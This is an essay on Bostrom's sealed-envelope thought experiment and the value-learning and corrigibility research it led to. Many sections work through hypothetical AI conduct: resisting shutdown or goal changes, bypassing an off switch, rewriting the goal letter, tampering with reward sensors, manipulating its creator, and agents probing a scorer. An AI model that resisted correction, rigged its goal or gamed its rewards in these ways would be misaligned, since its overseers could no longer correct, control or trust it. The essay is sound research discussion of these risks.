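# Bostrom's sealed envelope: an AI whose goal is written where it has not yet read it

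## The sealed envelope as Bostrom describes it

The sealed envelope is a thought experiment about an AI that has a goal but does not yet know what the goal requires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking. It takes up about a page of chapter 12 (pp. 192–193 in the first edition). The AI's goal is to realize whatever values are described in a letter inside a sealed envelope. It has not read the letter, so it must work out from other evidence what the values probably are, and it must act in the meantime.

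The example illustrates one answer to what Bostrom calls the value-loading problem, the problem of how to get an AI to pursue a chosen value as its final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) illustrates the difference with a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It may take up mining, but only to get raw material, and it would try something else if mining stopped helping.

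Bostrom (2012) had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an intelligent machine need not have good goals. Someone has to give it the right one, and it is hard to find the right time to do so. An AI that is not yet very intelligent may be unable to represent a value such as justice. A superintelligent AI could represent it, but would by then have other goals and a reason to stop anyone from changing them.

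### Why the programmer cannot write "happiness"

The obvious plan is to write the goal in code. The programmer needs a rule for choosing actions, because anything much more complicated than tic-tac-toe has too many possible situations to list the right action for each. Bostrom uses the standard rule from decision theory, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is by some standard, and an action's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of one worth −50 has an expected utility of 4, so the agent would prefer an action certain to bring an outcome worth 5. No real machine could do this calculation over all possible outcomes, and Bostrom treats it as an ideal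 that a machine might approximate.

Now suppose that the programmer wants the AI to promote happiness. The utility function should give each possible world a number in proportion to the happiness in it. But programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it, and a philosopher's paraphrase in terms of enjoyment or human nature only adds more words that need defining. The chain of definitions has to end in things like mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom compares our values to eyesight. Finding the pepper jar in the kitchen feels effortless because we don't notice the enormous amount of computation the brain does. He thinks that our simple-seeming wishes hide complexity in the same way. Direct coding might work for someone who cared only about getting the digits of pi. He judges it "hopelessly out of reach" for any plausible human value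 in a machine meant to become superintelligent and act on its own, though he concedes in a note that much better software libraries could conceivably change this.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought this line of argument seriously flawed. *Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group on the book, quotes his review at length. Davis objects that computer vision is also a central problem of AI, yet Bostrom assumes researchers will solve it. He sees no reason why ethics should be harder. A machine able to manipulate people, he argues, would need a firm grasp of what they consider moral, and he cannot see what would then stop anyone from getting it to follow that morality.

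Bostrom accepts half of this. He expects a superintelligence to understand human intentions easily, and thinks the hard part is making it care about them. But Davis has a point against typing out a definition by hand. If the machine is going to acquire a concept of happiness anyway, it would be better to use that concept than to write a worse one in advance. Bostrom's own preferred approach starts from roughly this idea.

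### The letter and the barge

Bostrom uses the sealed envelope to illustrate how an approach he calls value learning might work. The programmers give the AI a fixed goal that specifies some values only indirectly, and leave the AI to work out what those values are.

Bostrom imagines that someone writes a description of a set of values on a piece of paper and seals it in an envelope. Programmers then create an agent with human-level general intelligence and give it this final goal: "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." At first the agent does not know what those values are, but it can form hypotheses and assign them probabilities based on its prior beliefs and its observations, which may include other human texts and patterns in human behavior. From these it can tell that the note is more likely to contain "minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering" or "maximize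 returns to shareholders" than "cover all lakes with plastic shopping bags", because people often write down aims like the first two and hardly anyone wants the third. The agent is predicting what a human author would write rather than judging which values are good.

Nothing in Bostrom's set-up forbids the agent to open the envelope. He writes that "The agent does not initially know what is written in the envelope", and "initially" leaves open that it could find out later. *Superintelligence* (2020), a book blog's summary of the chapter, instead describes the AI as unable to know the contents at first, which makes the lack of information more like a barrier. Bostrom predicts that the agent would see great instrumental value in learning more about the letter, because it could pursue almost any value more effectively once it knew which value it was. He never describes the agent opening the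 envelope, but his next image assumes that its ignorance can end.

In that image the agent is a barge, and several tugboats pull it in different directions. Each tugboat stands for one hypothesis about the final value, and more probable hypotheses have more powerful engines. New evidence strengthens some engines and weakens others, so the barge changes course. Bostrom hopes that the combined pull will at first take the barge toward places where it can learn more and keep it off "the shoals of irreversible destruction". Later, in open sea, only one tugboat still pulls with any force, and the barge heads straight for the value the agent has discovered.

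The picture depends on the tugboats pulling in the same direction on some questions. The hypothesis about injustice and the hypothesis about shareholders would lead the AI to spend money differently, but both give it reason to find out what is in the letter and to avoid wrecking the world before anyone knows.

An agent that is uncertain about its goal averages the score of each whole action over the possible goals, so a useless compromise scores badly. One participant in the reading group, commenting under *Superintelligence 21*, worried that such an agent would do a bit of everything and nothing useful, and pointed out that children who watch an adult settle on the single most likely aim. Suppose two values are equally likely, committing to one of them is worth 10 if it is the right one and nothing otherwise, and a half-hearted mixture is worth 1 either way. Committing has an expected utility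 of 5 and the mixture has 1, so the agent would commit or, better still, first find out which value is right.

### A goal that stays put

The agent's goal, to realize the values in the letter, never changes. Bostrom writes that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal." *Superintelligence 21* compares the agent to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what the friend needs. That person acts on a best guess, keeps asking questions, and still has the same purpose after learning that the friend needs a lift to the airport.

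Bostrom contrasts value learning, in which the programmers never have to replace the AI's goals, with motivational scaffolding, another approach from the same chapter. In scaffolding, the programmers first give the AI simple interim goals that they can write explicitly, then use the richer concepts it develops to install the goals they really wanted. But the interim goals are final goals for as long as the AI has them, so it has reason to resist losing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length study of how to build a benevolent AI, gives the example of an AI with three final goals. If it lets the programmers delete the third, its future self will work for only two. The AI judges that future by its current goals, so it refuses the change in order to fulfill all three. Bostrom suggests limiting the AI's abilities until its goals are replaced, or giving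 it an interim goal of welcoming such changes, but the AI might still become too powerful before the replacement.

A value learner needs a value criterion, the condition that a utility function must meet to count as the right one. A utility function is neither true nor false, so an agent cannot assign it a probability, but it can assign a probability to the claim that the function meets the criterion. In the envelope example, the claim is that the function is the one the letter describes. Bostrom's formula for a value learner weights each candidate utility function by the probability that this claim is true of it.

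A different criterion would produce a different agent. The criterion could be that a utility function matches a particular person's preferences, or that it is the one somebody would have chosen to install after thinking things through. Davis's own suggestion, which has the same structure, is to name some admirable dead people whose biographies the AI has read and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Any criterion has to connect what the AI perceives with hypotheses about value, or the AI could not tell what counts as evidence.

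### Yudkowsky and Dewey

Bostrom credits his predecessors for the approach. In Box 11 of the chapter, he describes a scheme that Yudkowsky had named "external reference semantics". The AI aims at some property F, knowing little about F except that the programmers are probably trying to convey information about it when they talk about "friendliness". The AI therefore has a reason to learn more about F.

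The name makes sense given the alternatives that Yudkowsky rejected. If an AI aims at whatever its own concept of friendliness contains, it can succeed by rewriting the concept into something easy. Permanently fixing the goal as the present description of friendliness removes that incentive, but the AI will then resist programmers who try to correct a mistake, because it treats the description as correct by definition. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat the description as an approximation to something outside itself, so that it would take a correction as information about its goal.

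He works through how much one remark could teach such an AI. In the example, an action is friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds, and the programmer says so in 72,000 of those. The action is unfriendly in the other 10,000, and the programmer mistakenly calls it friendly in 100 of those. An AI that hears "friendly" can raise its confidence from 90 percent to 99.86 percent (72,000 out of 72,100). On Yudkowsky's figures, even silence raises it from 90 percent to about 95 percent, because programmers speak up more readily when something is wrong.

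Bostrom adapts the formal treatment of the idea in Daniel Dewey's 2011 conference paper, *Learning What to Value*. Dewey criticized reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by rewarding it for what it does. Such an agent aims to maximize expected reward, which its makers do not want for its own sake. He proposed agents that could learn and maximize a utility function they did not know at the start, provided that their designers told them what counts as evidence about it.

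*Superintelligence 21* illustrates the difference with an owner who keeps commenting that certain actions are "friendly". A reward-seeker would want to hear the word as often as possible and would gladly trick the owner into repeating it. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about something else it cares about, and tricking the owner would only make that evidence unreliable.

A commenter there objected that the AI has only the owner's remarks to learn from, so extorting them fits the training data as well as deserving them does. The reply was that this depends on the model the AI brings to the data. If it takes the owner's remark to be an effect of the action's being friendly, then forcing the remark achieves nothing. That seems right, but the designer still has to make sure that the AI has this model. Yudkowsky had warned of the same problem. A machine can attach numbers to its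 goals, but "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," because the machine can adjust the numbers whenever certain signals arrive and still treat the signals as the real goal.

### Bostrom's verdict

Bostrom writes on page 201 that value learning, if it worked, might be the most ideal solution to the value-loading problem, but that for the present it was "a research program rather than an available technique". Nobody knew how hard it would be to formally specify a criterion that refers to the right facts about human value. Because real values are not written down in an envelope, an AI would probably have to infer them from something like human brains or behavior. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that machines will have to infer people's values from their other values as well as from what they do, and says this ability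 still has to be developed.

Bostrom treats the question of what to write in the envelope separately, in chapter 13. Every approach to value loading faces this question, since even a perfect method of installing values doesn't help people who install the wrong ones. He observes that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. He would rather leave part of the choice to the superintelligence than fix today's best guess forever.

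## The view that uncertainty about its goal makes an AI investigate and take care

An agent whose goal is written in a sealed letter has good reasons to behave well at first, even if nobody programs curiosity or caution into it. It investigates because knowing the goal is useful, and it takes care because some of its actions cannot be undone. If it destroys something irreplaceable and then learns that its goal required that thing, it can no longer achieve the goal.

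Bostrom applies this to one of the worst outcomes he considers, in which a powerful AI turns the whole planet into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. An agent with nearly any goal has a reason to acquire resources, and so does the envelope agent. But if it thinks the letter is likely enough to concern human welfare, it will hold back, because going ahead "would risk permanently destroying its ability to realize its final value". It would lose much less by waiting, since it could still use the planet later.

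### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom gives the formal version in Box 10 (pp. 194–196). The agent chooses the action y that gives the highest value of

sum over w of [ P(w | E, y) × sum over U of ( U(w) × P(V(U) | w) ) ]

The vertical bar means "given". E is all the evidence the agent has when it decides, and w is a possible world, one complete way things could be. P(w | E, y) is the probability that w is the actual world, given the evidence and supposing that the agent does y. U is a candidate utility function, and U(w) is the score it gives w. V stands for the value criterion, so V(U) is the claim that U is the function the letter describes, and P(V(U) | w) is the probability that this claim is true if w is the actual world.

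To evaluate an action with the formula, the agent scores one possible world by every candidate utility function, weights each score by the probability that the candidate is the right one in that world, and adds the results. It does the same for every other world, weights each world's total by the probability of that world given the action, and adds the weighted totals. It then repeats the calculation for the next action.

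The last term is simple in the envelope case. The letter's contents are a fact about the world, so a full enough description of a world includes them. The probability is then 1 for the function the letter describes and 0 for all others. This turns the agent's uncertainty about its goal into ordinary uncertainty about which world it is in, which the agent can reduce by looking. The formula has no bonus for looking itself, so investigation scores well only because it lets the agent do what the letter asks.

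Suppose the agent has two hypotheses. With probability p, the goal in the letter is human welfare. Otherwise, it is something that needs no humans, such as a very long list of prime numbers. The agent can start promoting welfare at once, convert the planet at once to pursue the other goal, or first find out which goal is in the letter and then pursue it.

| Action | Score if the letter asks for welfare | Score if it asks for something that needs no humans | Expected utility at p = 0.7 |
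|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once on the welfare guess | 100 | 10 | 73 |
| Convert the planet at once | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Find out first | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Finding out first loses 5 points to delay but still comes out well ahead. It is the best choice for any p between 0.05 and about 0.944. The argument is attractive because the designers don't have to get the agent's initial guess right, as long as it isn't wildly wrong. A slower investigation narrows the range. If finding out first scored only 80, it would be the best choice for p between 0.2 and about 0.78.

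The agent is careful only within this range. Below 0.05 it converts the planet, and above 0.944 it acts on the welfare guess without checking. Its caution therefore depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Bostrom acknowledges this by assuming a "sufficiently high probability" for human welfare. He adds in a note that designers would have to give the AI sensible initial beliefs before it became strong enough to resist correction.

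The scores cause a less obvious problem. An agent with a single goal makes the same choices whether its best outcome counts as 100 or as 100,000, so the goal doesn't determine which number to use. But an agent that averages over two goals needs a way to scale their scores against each other. If we multiply the second goal's scores by 1,000 and keep p at 0.7, converting the planet is worth 30,000 and finding out first is worth 28,566.5. The agent would then kill everyone on a 30 percent chance that the second goal is its own, to avoid losing the 5 percent of that goal's value that a delay would take away.

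Bostrom concedes in note 17 that the formula needs utilities that the agent can compare and average, and that this is generally problematic. Designers could put every goal on a scale from 0 to 100, as in the table, but they would then be deciding how much each goal should count, including goals they had never thought of.

An AI that wants to find something out will not necessarily be careful about how it does so, either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents in a hacking incident seemed mainly motivated by learning how the scorer worked, though they were not built as value learners.

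### When the owner says "stop"

A reinforcement learner wants to hear its owner say "friendly", while a value learner treats the word as evidence. *Superintelligence 21* points out that a value learner may therefore do something it does not expect its owner to call friendly, if the values it has learned from the word so far support it. That could be an advantage when the owner is shortsighted, but it is less welcome when the AI has learned the wrong lesson and the owner is trying to stop it.

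The computer scientist Stuart Russell later developed a form of the argument that deals directly with stopping the machine. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Russell and his colleagues study such machines with assistance games, in which a person and a machine receive the same payoff but only the person knows what the payoff depends on.

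The AI's unknown goal is now in a person's mind instead of in a letter. The blogger Scott Alexander compares the two in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), where he introduces the idea with an AI that must maximize whatever is written in an envelope in a safe deposit box. He then imagines a robot babysitter with fixed instructions to take the children to the park on Saturdays. It tries to do so even when the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. A robot whose goal was to do what the mother wanted would treat the barricade as strong evidence that she didn't want the children to go.

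In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduce the situation to one decision by a robot that is considering some act. The robot can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

Suppose the act is worth +40 to the human with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Going ahead has an expected utility of 0 (24 minus 24), and so does switching off. If the robot waits, the human permits the act when it is worth +40 and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40, or 24. Because the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

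Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the act could be either good or bad. Even a robot that was 99 percent sure of the +40 would gain a little, since going ahead would be worth 39 and waiting 39.6. The envelope agent has the same reason to read its letter, except that the robot gets its information from the human's decision. The robot benefits only if it treats that decision as evidence. If it thought the switch went off at random, it would gain nothing by waiting.

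In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth doubts that we can count on this, because an AI might not value learning, and one that did might still not learn our actual preferences.

Human error also weakens the result. If the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, waiting is still worth 19.2 to the robot that was 60 percent sure. But for the robot that was 99 percent sure, waiting is now worth only about 35.6, less than the 39 from going ahead, so that robot bypasses the human.

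Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But designers then have to get the amount of uncertainty right, because a machine with too little is hard to correct and one with too much isn't much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot dealing with a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

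A perfectly rational human may still lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code for 1.0 gains 3 on 1.0 and loses 1 on 2.0. Running code for 2.0 gains 5 on 2.0, but it crashes 1.0 and loses 5.

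If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. Garber and colleagues also prove that a simple remedy, giving the human more information, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

The assistant in this game serves the human well when it skips the question, because the two share a payoff and the assistant is right about the payoffs. An AI that was wrong about them could skip the question by the same reasoning.

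### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky bases his objection on this possibility.

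He imagines an AI that thinks its true goal is one of three. It starts on the first, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that the first was wrong. The other two are now equally likely. Suppose the AI would score 100 by pursuing the right one, 10 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by compromising between them. If it shut down, the humans would achieve 60 on their own, by the standard of the right goal. Guessing has an expected score of only 55, so the AI should shut down.

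But the AI can also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If this is worth 95, the AI should resist shutdown. Once it has learned everything it can, uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer to anyone. A sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this, so it has a reason to protect itself now.

Making the AI believe that it can learn nothing more from watching people would not block this, as Arbital explains. The AI was willing to shut down only because it thought that people, left to themselves, would serve the right goal well, whichever it was. If so, their actions are evidence about which goal is right, and the AI can learn from them.

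Suppose that the agent opens Bostrom's envelope and reads "maximize returns to shareholders", which leaves it with only one hypothesis about its goal. The author then rushes in to explain that she wrote this in a bad mood and would like to change it. The agent's goal is to realize the values described in the letter, whatever its author now prefers. Her regret gives it no new evidence about the letter's contents, and if she might interfere, it has a reason to stop her.

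### What if the prior is wrong?

An AI can ignore correction long before it has learned everything. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a game in which an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct and can advise the AI. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI think the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says, and it also ignores a shutdown command when Carey adds one to the game.

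The disaster happens in only 5 percent of cases, but it lowers the expected value by 2.5 in a game where no outcome is worth more than 2. The faulty AI is uncertain about what the human prefers, but its uncertainty doesn't extend to the mistake. If the designers force it to obey the shutdown command, the human can secure an expected value of 0.9, unless the AI finds a way to avoid situations where the command works. Carey points out that a shutdown button is supposed to work when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on a flawless prior. He would prefer a guarantee that requires only one small, verified part of the system to be correct.

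The error need not be as crude as a flipped sign. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The robot assumes that the person places blocks as someone working alone would. At one point, placing a block on the side is the only sensible next step toward the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two equally sensible steps toward the other shape. Seeing the person place that block can therefore at most double the odds the robot assigns to the right shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it will still assign that shape a higher probability, and nothing the person does can stop it from building the wrong one.

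The remedy is for the robot to consider why the person chose that block, given that a robot was watching. Someone who wanted the other shape could have put the block on top, so a block on the side is a deliberate signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, a robot that reasons this way learns the goal in one step, whatever its initial belief. This helps Russell's side because the robot depends much less on that initial belief, though the right goal still has to be among the candidates.

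Russell's reply to Yudkowsky, which Alexander publishes in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, depends on that condition. Russell says an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave it a prior that ruled out all the better ones. With a broad prior, he argues, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If the prior left out the true goal but included one that differed from it by 0.1 percent, people might still get 99.9 percent of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

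Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain about its goal. It will then act on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He thinks that under any learning rule people now know how to write, this average will be so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything we care about. He grants that a perfect rule would produce an AI that did what we want, but says that even that AI would not let anyone edit the rule.

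Alexander does not pick a winner, but he thinks Russell's argument works unless the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's does. That description of the dispute seems right to me, and it means that uncertainty alone cannot settle it.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for assistance games in which a person and an assistant interact repeatedly. With these methods, the pair can approach about 63 percent of the best joint strategy's payoff in the long run, and guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

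*AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help build in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of roughly 10^400 structures. The assistant contributed about 27 percent of the goal when it worked with a simulated human on structures that were not in its training. This suggests that an assistant can help even when its prior is very broad. But every possible goal was an arrangement of blocks, and the researchers could specify in advance exactly what achieving it meant.

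## The view that the hard part is fixing what the goal refers to

Unlike the Minecraft researchers, the designer of the envelope agent has only the phrase "the values described in the envelope", and something in the agent has to connect that phrase to the right piece of paper and interpret the writing correctly. Bostrom discusses this problem right after the barge (pp. 193–197). Uncertainty makes an agent careful about whatever its goal refers to, even if that is the wrong thing.

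### Overwriting the letter

Bostrom points out that if the goal refers to the letter simply as a physical object, the agent may do best by replacing the original values written on it with something easier to satisfy. His example is a value that requires only that there be no largest integer, which is already true.

Suppose the agent could satisfy the original values to at most 60 percent and the integer value to 100 percent. If its goal is to realize whatever values are in the letter at the end, it scores 60 by leaving the letter alone and 100 by rewriting it, so it rewrites the letter. If its goal is to realize the values that were in the letter when the author sealed it, the original values still determine its score after a rewrite, so it scores at most 60, minus whatever it wastes on rewriting.

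The agent that rewrites the letter has not misunderstood anything. If the letter is undated, different utility functions meet the value criterion in different worlds, and the agent's actions help determine which world it ends up in. Bostrom says the agent could "lean back and crack its knuckles" after rewriting it, but he thinks a disaster is more likely. For example, the agent can never be completely certain that the new text is still in place, so it might use every resource it can get to guard the letter.

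Tying the reference to a date requires the designer to define time. Bostrom considers pointing to a clock. Suppose the goal refers to the letter's contents when a certain clock shows noon on March 1. The agent could rewrite the letter on March 2 and then turn the clock back.

### Learning that the agent can rig

The same problem arises without a sealed envelope. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes an agent that considers cake and death equally likely to be the right value, an idea taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. A cake is worth 1 if cake is the right value, and each death is worth 1 if death is. Before acting, the agent can ask which value is right.

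If the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which are divided between cake and death, asking is worth 1 and killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The obvious fix is to judge each possible future by the value that is correct in that future, as Bostrom's formula does. Asking is then worth 2, the average of 1 for one cake and 3 for three deaths, so the agent asks.

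But Armstrong shows that the repaired agent can still go wrong. Suppose it can predict that the answer will be "cake", but its values change only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it kills three people instead of asking.

An agent with a properly dated letter would have no reason to do this. If the letter asks for cake, killing scores nothing, whether or not the agent has opened the envelope. Armstrong's general condition, "conservation of expected ethics", is that no action may change the probability the agent expects, on average, to assign to a value later. The agent can still learn, but it should already hold any belief it knows it will hold later.

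The condition also has to hold given any particular fact. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. Hearing that "the moral value is the hard one" would leave cake and death equally likely overall, but it would lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would avoid hearing it.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with the process by which it learns its goal, rigging it and influencing it. A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can shift the goal it expects, on average, to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the goal and the agent can only discover them. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but an unriggable process can still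 go badly.

In their example, a coin toss decides which color an agent plays in a game of chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Swapping leaves "white wins" and "black wins" equally likely to become its goal, so the process isn't riggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

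Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent that can ask its parents whether it should become a banker or a doctor. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks, it gives each career half the weight. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it learned not to ask and went for the money. This scored 4.9 under that equal weighting, but −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it. Another agent, whose goal was whatever its mother would say if asked, went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

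They use an envelope to explain the difference. An agent told to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward. The problem disappears if the instruction refers to what would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence of what would have been there without the agent.

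An agent may also leave its goal alone and tamper with the evidence. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chess-playing agent that learns from a reward signal what it should value. It believes losing is worth −1 with probability two-thirds and +1 with probability one-third. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report +1. It will then take the report as proof that losing is good, so it expects to score 1.

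To fix this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions after which the agent expects each reward with the probability implied by its beliefs about the goal. Those beliefs imply a one-third chance of seeing +1 after a loss. Tampering would make +1 certain, so the agent is not allowed to tamper. Losing is then worth −1/3, and the agent tries to avoid it. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how best to make the agent's beliefs about rewards agree with its beliefs about the goal.

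### When the author is still alive

A letter's contents are fixed when it is sealed, but people's preferences keep changing, and the AI's own behavior can change them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Sealing the letter stops the agent from rewriting its goal, but it also stops an author who wrote the letter in a bad mood from correcting it.

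Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, considers several compromises. An AI could always serve its user as she is at that moment. It would have no reason to make her easier to please later, but its goal would change whenever she did. It could instead serve her as she was when she switched it on. That goal is more stable, but the AI might manipulate her later self, or stop her from shutting it down, on behalf of her earlier self.

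Another proposal is for the AI to plan as if it could not manipulate its creator. Demski imagines that the creator, Sally, is in a room with Ben, and both are equally easy to influence. The AI plans as if Sally were immune, so it expects her and Ben to react differently to the same remark, when in fact they will react the same way. Its plans may then make no sense in the real world.

Armstrong suggests adjusting the agent's score to offset a change of goal. If it expects to score 60 with its old goal and 20 with the new one, it gains 40 points when it switches. If it expects 100 with the new goal, it loses 40 points. Either way it expects 60, so it has no reason to block the change or to bring it about. But it also has no reason to look after the mechanism that lets people change its goal, and it might build other agents that lack one, so people still have to make sure they can correct it.

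### Reading the letter as its author meant it

An agent that has found the right letter, at the right time, can still misread it. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, which means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way its authors did not intend. In chapter 8 he imagines an AI with the goal of making us happy, which it achieves by turning us into digital minds that replay one drugged episode forever. If the letter contained only the words "make people happy", the AI could still do this even if its goal specified exactly which letter to follow and at what time.

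Yudkowsky's early work includes a partial answer, which he called "causal validity semantics". Bostrom explains in Box 11 that, under this approach, the AI should do something like what the programmers were trying to tell it, so it should model how they came to say what they said. If the author of the letter made a typo, the agent would correct it. This is better than following the text literally, but the goal now refers to the author's intention, which is much harder to identify than a piece of paper.

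The reference also has to survive what Bostrom calls ontological crises, in which an AI's picture of the world changes so much that its old terms for values no longer clearly apply. He wants to install the AI's motivation early, while its concepts are still crude. Its final value has to be somewhere in its system of concepts, but the whole system must be open to revision. If the AI comes to describe the world entirely in terms of quantum fields, it must work out which patterns in those fields are letters and which are people. Its understanding of the value should improve as it learns, without drifting into something its programmers would hate. Bostrom writes that how to do this "remains an open question."

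John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this difficulty already arises in human values. People care about trees, friends and other people's happiness, and infer all of these from what they see and hear. In a statistical model, quantities inferred this way are called latent variables. Our values take them as inputs, and so depend partly on our own model of the world. But we also want the things themselves, and would not be content merely to believe that our friends are happy.

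Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, and not just to believe that the ghosts are happy, but ghosts don't exist. If the AI adopts the person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own model, that model may not contain what the person values. The concept of a tree is less of a problem, because even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tree tells you something about others. The problem is to say when a concept refers to something in the world, and what it refers to.

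Asking people to judge the results does not avoid this problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but the person notices only when the pictures include a news photo of a mass grave. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

Behavior doesn't reveal everything a person values either, because someone can care about a stranger their choices will never affect. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* has a good answer to this part of the problem. We can be confident that someone doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, without having seen them near one, because a scorpion threatens other things that people value. But the paper assumes that the AI already aims to maximize the values it learns.

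Demski gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by saying that these please their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep their other values, abandon everything they had justified this way, or try to work out which values they would have had anyway. They might not trust their first reaction. If the letter contained only "keep our ancestors' ghosts happy", an agent that took it literally might find that every action scored the same.

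Demski proposes that the AI use models that, according to human beliefs, track the things people care about. Suppose people want to end depression, but the AI sees only a cluster of interacting symptoms and has no single quantity called "depression". It should not just convince everyone that depression is over, and using our cruder concept would waste what it knows. But we might trust an expert psychiatrist's judgment of who is depressed over our own, and we could come to trust an AI in the same way. This seems more promising than translating every human concept into the AI's terms, since there may be no good translation, but it relies on people being good judges of which AI to trust.

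### Do language models already understand the letter?

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand us, and thought the hard part would be making it care. But he also wanted the right motivation in place before the AI "becomes capable of fully representing human concepts". Language models can discuss happiness and justice sensibly while people can still retrain them, so designers may not have to instill the motivation before the AI understands the concepts.

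Readers were still arguing in 2025 about whether this counts against him. Some think Bostrom assumed that nobody would have a usable representation of happiness until an AI was too powerful to correct, and that language models have proved him wrong. Others cite his remark in chapter 8 that "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", and reply that he would be wrong only if there were a way to turn an AI's early understanding into its goal. The second reading fits his words better. But page 196 suggests that he expected designers to choose a goal before they had an AI that understood it, and on that point events have gone better than he feared.

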